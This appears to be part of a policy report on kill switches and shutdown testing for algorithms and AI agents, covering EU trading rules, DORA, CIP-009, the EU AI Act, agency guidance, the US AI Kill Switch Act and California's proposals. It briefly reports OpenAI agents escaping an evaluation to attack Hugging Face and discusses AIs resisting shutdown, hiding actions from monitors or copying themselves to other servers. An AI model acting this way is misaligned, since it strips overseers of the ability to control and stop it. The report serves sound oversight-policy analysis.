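Under the EU's trading rules, which have applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. These measures would not have been enough for Knight Capital's staff in 2012, because cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades or stop a faulty program from sending new orders. The regulation therefore also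 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

Once a year the firm tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with heavy traffic, since a kill function that works in light traffic may fail under load. It tests with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months, and with twice the highest volume of trades from the same period. The tests must not affect live trading, so the firm needs a replica. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors review it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it, but nobody outside the firm has to see the kill function work.

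DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, including switching to backup systems. Authorities also select some firms for "threat-led" tests, in which a red team attacks live production systems, as in the European TIBER-EU exercises. Under detailed rules from 2025, the active attack must last at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own with permission, but must hire outside testers for every third test.

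Of the rules in force here, DORA comes closest to requiring a live test of human intervention. However, the test it requires is about whether staff can find and contain an intruder, and a bank could complete it without halting any of its own algorithms.

Version 6 of CIP-009, which covers the computers that monitor and control the high-voltage grid, requires operators to test their recovery plans for the more important systems at least every 15 months. A tabletop exercise is enough, and recovery from a real incident also counts. For the most critical systems, operators must also run a practical exercise every 36 months in an environment that represents the live one. They have to check that a sample of their backup information is usable, which would have exposed GitLab's failed backups. They must also write down any lessons within 90 days.

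Testing recovery every 15 months can reveal an expired account or a missing backup, but it can't establish that recovery is reliable. That schedule produces eight tests in ten years, and even if all eight succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 31%.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of water, gas and electricity networks. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

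Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it. The tests must check, against measures the provider has set in advance, whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. An engineer could satisfy much of this by pressing the stop button and confirming that the system halts. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't require a timed drill with those people. By contrast, the US nuclear guidance on control rooms expects a company to put real crews through scenarios on a simulator.

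For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and public authorities can investigate later. An outside body has a role mainly in biometric systems.

Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. The provider submits a plan to the national authority and normally needs the consent of the people involved. The trial can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the provider must suspend the trial after a serious incident if it can't reduce the risk immediately. A provider could use such a trial to test a live stop, but Article 60 doesn't require it to.

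The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Technical standards may eventually provide more detail on what makes a good test. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification that covers transferring control between machine and person and verifying that people can control the system. They note that such standards are more voluntary than regulation but often more precise. They add that some grid operations, such as balancing loads within milliseconds, are too fast for a person to interrupt. There, engineers have to build the safeguard into the system and test that instead.

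### Advice from cyber-security agencies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice on 20 August 2026 as a stopgap until formal guidance replaces it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the advice calls for the ability to halt an agent immediately, named responsibility for each agent's operations, and real-time monitoring. It also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The magazine's summary does not mention testing the halt, so an organisation could believe it had followed the advice without ever checking that it can stop an agent.

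Earlier guidance from the same agency sets a stricter condition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, before deploying an agent, organisations should decide who can stop it, and an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain is not ready for use. An organisation probably can't know whether it can contain an agent without having tried.

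Australia's national cyber-security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with foreign partners on 1 May. The guidance is mainly about limiting the problems that a stop would have to deal with. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks and introducing them gradually. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. The retailer might, for example, let the agent draft refunds for several months before it can send any.

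The US cyber-security agency CISA and its partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, add failsafes so that an AI can fail without disrupting essential operations, and try AI out away from production equipment first. Testing on an offline digital twin fits this last recommendation, but the guidance leaves each operator to decide how much testing is enough.

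### The AI Kill Switch Act

A draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, although The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* presents the bill as Congress's reply to the attack. U.S. House of Representatives records show that the sponsors introduced it on 23 July. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

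It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

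The word "maintain" is the closest the U.S. House of Representatives bill comes to a testing duty, and nobody would have to time the switch or rehearse using it. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, which could recommend tests. It would also verify a shutdown by audit, inspection or other technical evidence, but only after it had ordered the shutdown and the company had reported it complete. The first independent check of the switch might therefore take place during an emergency.

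A clause on small violations makes this weakness worse. The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders, but a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a company that finds a fault while testing its switch. Read literally, the clause could also excuse a company that discovers the fault only when the government orders a shutdown and the switch fails.

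The definition of an incident also has a gap. The government could order a stop after an AI had interfered with a shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitor, escaped control, or unintentionally caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Events during red-teaming or other structured testing don't count, and that exclusion could cover the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during an evaluation. The department could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had left it, but it would be better to settle that in the text beforehand.

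### California's order and recommendations

In an order of 18 September 2026, Newsom told a state agency to submit recommendations by 16 November on several possible changes to the law. One was a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works.

The state published the resulting report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that developers have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Al Bayan's Arabic-language article, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, reports that developers would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers, and that the steps would include halting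 training, disabling agents and restricting access. It also reports that independent specialists would test the protocols periodically, partly to check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

This proposal would require much more evidence than the federal bill, and it includes the cloud companies. Including them matters because the suspension of Fable 5 in June had to go through Amazon and other firms. Legislators could also borrow from CIP-009 and let a real shutdown count as a test if the developer recorded when each platform stopped responding.

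The value of the verification depends on who does it. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The panel suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose. The verification system doesn't exist yet, and the State of California order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that want to do the verification.

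The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation, but the statement that CalMatters quotes does not mention the shutdown power.

### Who may order a stop

Someone must also have the right to use a working switch. The incident data in Oren Perez's legal study, *The Law of Stop*, provide limited evidence of who has that right in practice. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 cases, so someone or something stopped it in only about 240. Short public accounts of incidents may not record who gave the order or whether they had the right to give it.

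Perez's list of places to halt an agent runs from the model down to the electricity supply, which suggests why authority can be unclear. The retailer controls its agent's harness, but another company runs the model and perhaps a third owns the servers. Each can stop the part it controls but may not be able to order the others to act. The retailer's contracts should therefore specify whom it can call at night and how quickly they must respond.

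Laws and proposals differ on who should have the authority to stop a system. The EU's trading rules require compliance staff, who don't depend on the trades for their results, to have access to the kill function or constant direct contact with someone who does. The AI Act gives the responsibility to people chosen by the organisation using the system. Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Under California's proposal, the developer would respond first, and the state would step in only if the danger was severe and the developer could not or would not act.

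Consultation and escalation protect against rash decisions, but they take time. If a runaway agent does most of its damage within an hour, a government order will probably come too late, so the developer's staff must be able to act without one. A government power is more useful when a company refuses to stop or when the danger lasts for days. People with formal authority to intervene don't always use it. Anyone could press the stop button on the escalator near Boston, but riders walked past it for more than twenty minutes.

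### The dispute over a mandated switch

Critics doubt that a single switch could shut down a widely distributed AI. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told McEachran that AI runs in data centres, networks, laptops and phones, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Al Bayan writes that the California report acknowledges how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the developer's switch doesn't affect. During a cleanup of its own systems in July, OpenAI found one more version running six days after staff had reported everything off.

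This is a good argument against promising that a switch can stop "the AI", but it is less persuasive against a narrower requirement, such as stopping all use of one model on the developer's own servers and those of its cloud partners within 15 minutes. An independent tester could check whether a developer meets that requirement, and the largest commercial models mostly run on such servers. The missing version at OpenAI is a reason to test the inventory as well as the switch.

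A more serious objection is that a shutdown could harm customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in McEachran that work relying on a model could stop overnight if the model suddenly disappears, and that using the switch too readily could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. Neither estimates how large the harm would be, and all three speakers work for companies that sell security products.

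The federal bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version. A customer should still plan for a long interruption. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer, during which the order would stay in force. The retailer could therefore need to rely on its manual fallback for a week, even if the developer won.

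Some critics worry more about who controls the switch than about whether it works. The Next Web points out that under the bill, the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The bill requires stop orders to be proportionate and requires the department to report to Congress. But a company would first appeal to the department that issued the order, and the appeal would fail if the department didn't answer in time. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. California's shutdown orders would also remain in force during appeals.

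These are reasons to tighten the conditions for an order, and perhaps to require a quick decision from a judge, but not to leave developers unable to stop their models. The US government suspended Fable 5 before Congress had this bill, so not passing it wouldn't remove the risk of a disputed order. Better technical controls might have made that suspension less disruptive, because Anthropic had no way to block only the users the order named. A switch can also attract intruders, and the bill doesn't require developers to protect it.

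Supporters mostly defend a shutdown mandate as a minimum. According to a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions. Guccione accepts that a switch would not make AI secure, but thinks it would set a baseline for emergencies and let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of vendors' claims. His argument supports California's proposal better than the federal bill, because without a required test, customers would have only the developer's word that the switch works until the first emergency.

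Neither proposal would do much about companies that use AI agents without having tested how to stop them. McEachran reports that in a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells security products, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. Most of the organisations surveyed would fall far below the federal bill's thresholds.

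Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, might affect them indirectly, because it would have the US standards institute NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. The next day, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. For now, a retailer that wants its stop button tested will usually have to arrange the drill itself or require it in its contract with the agent's supplier.
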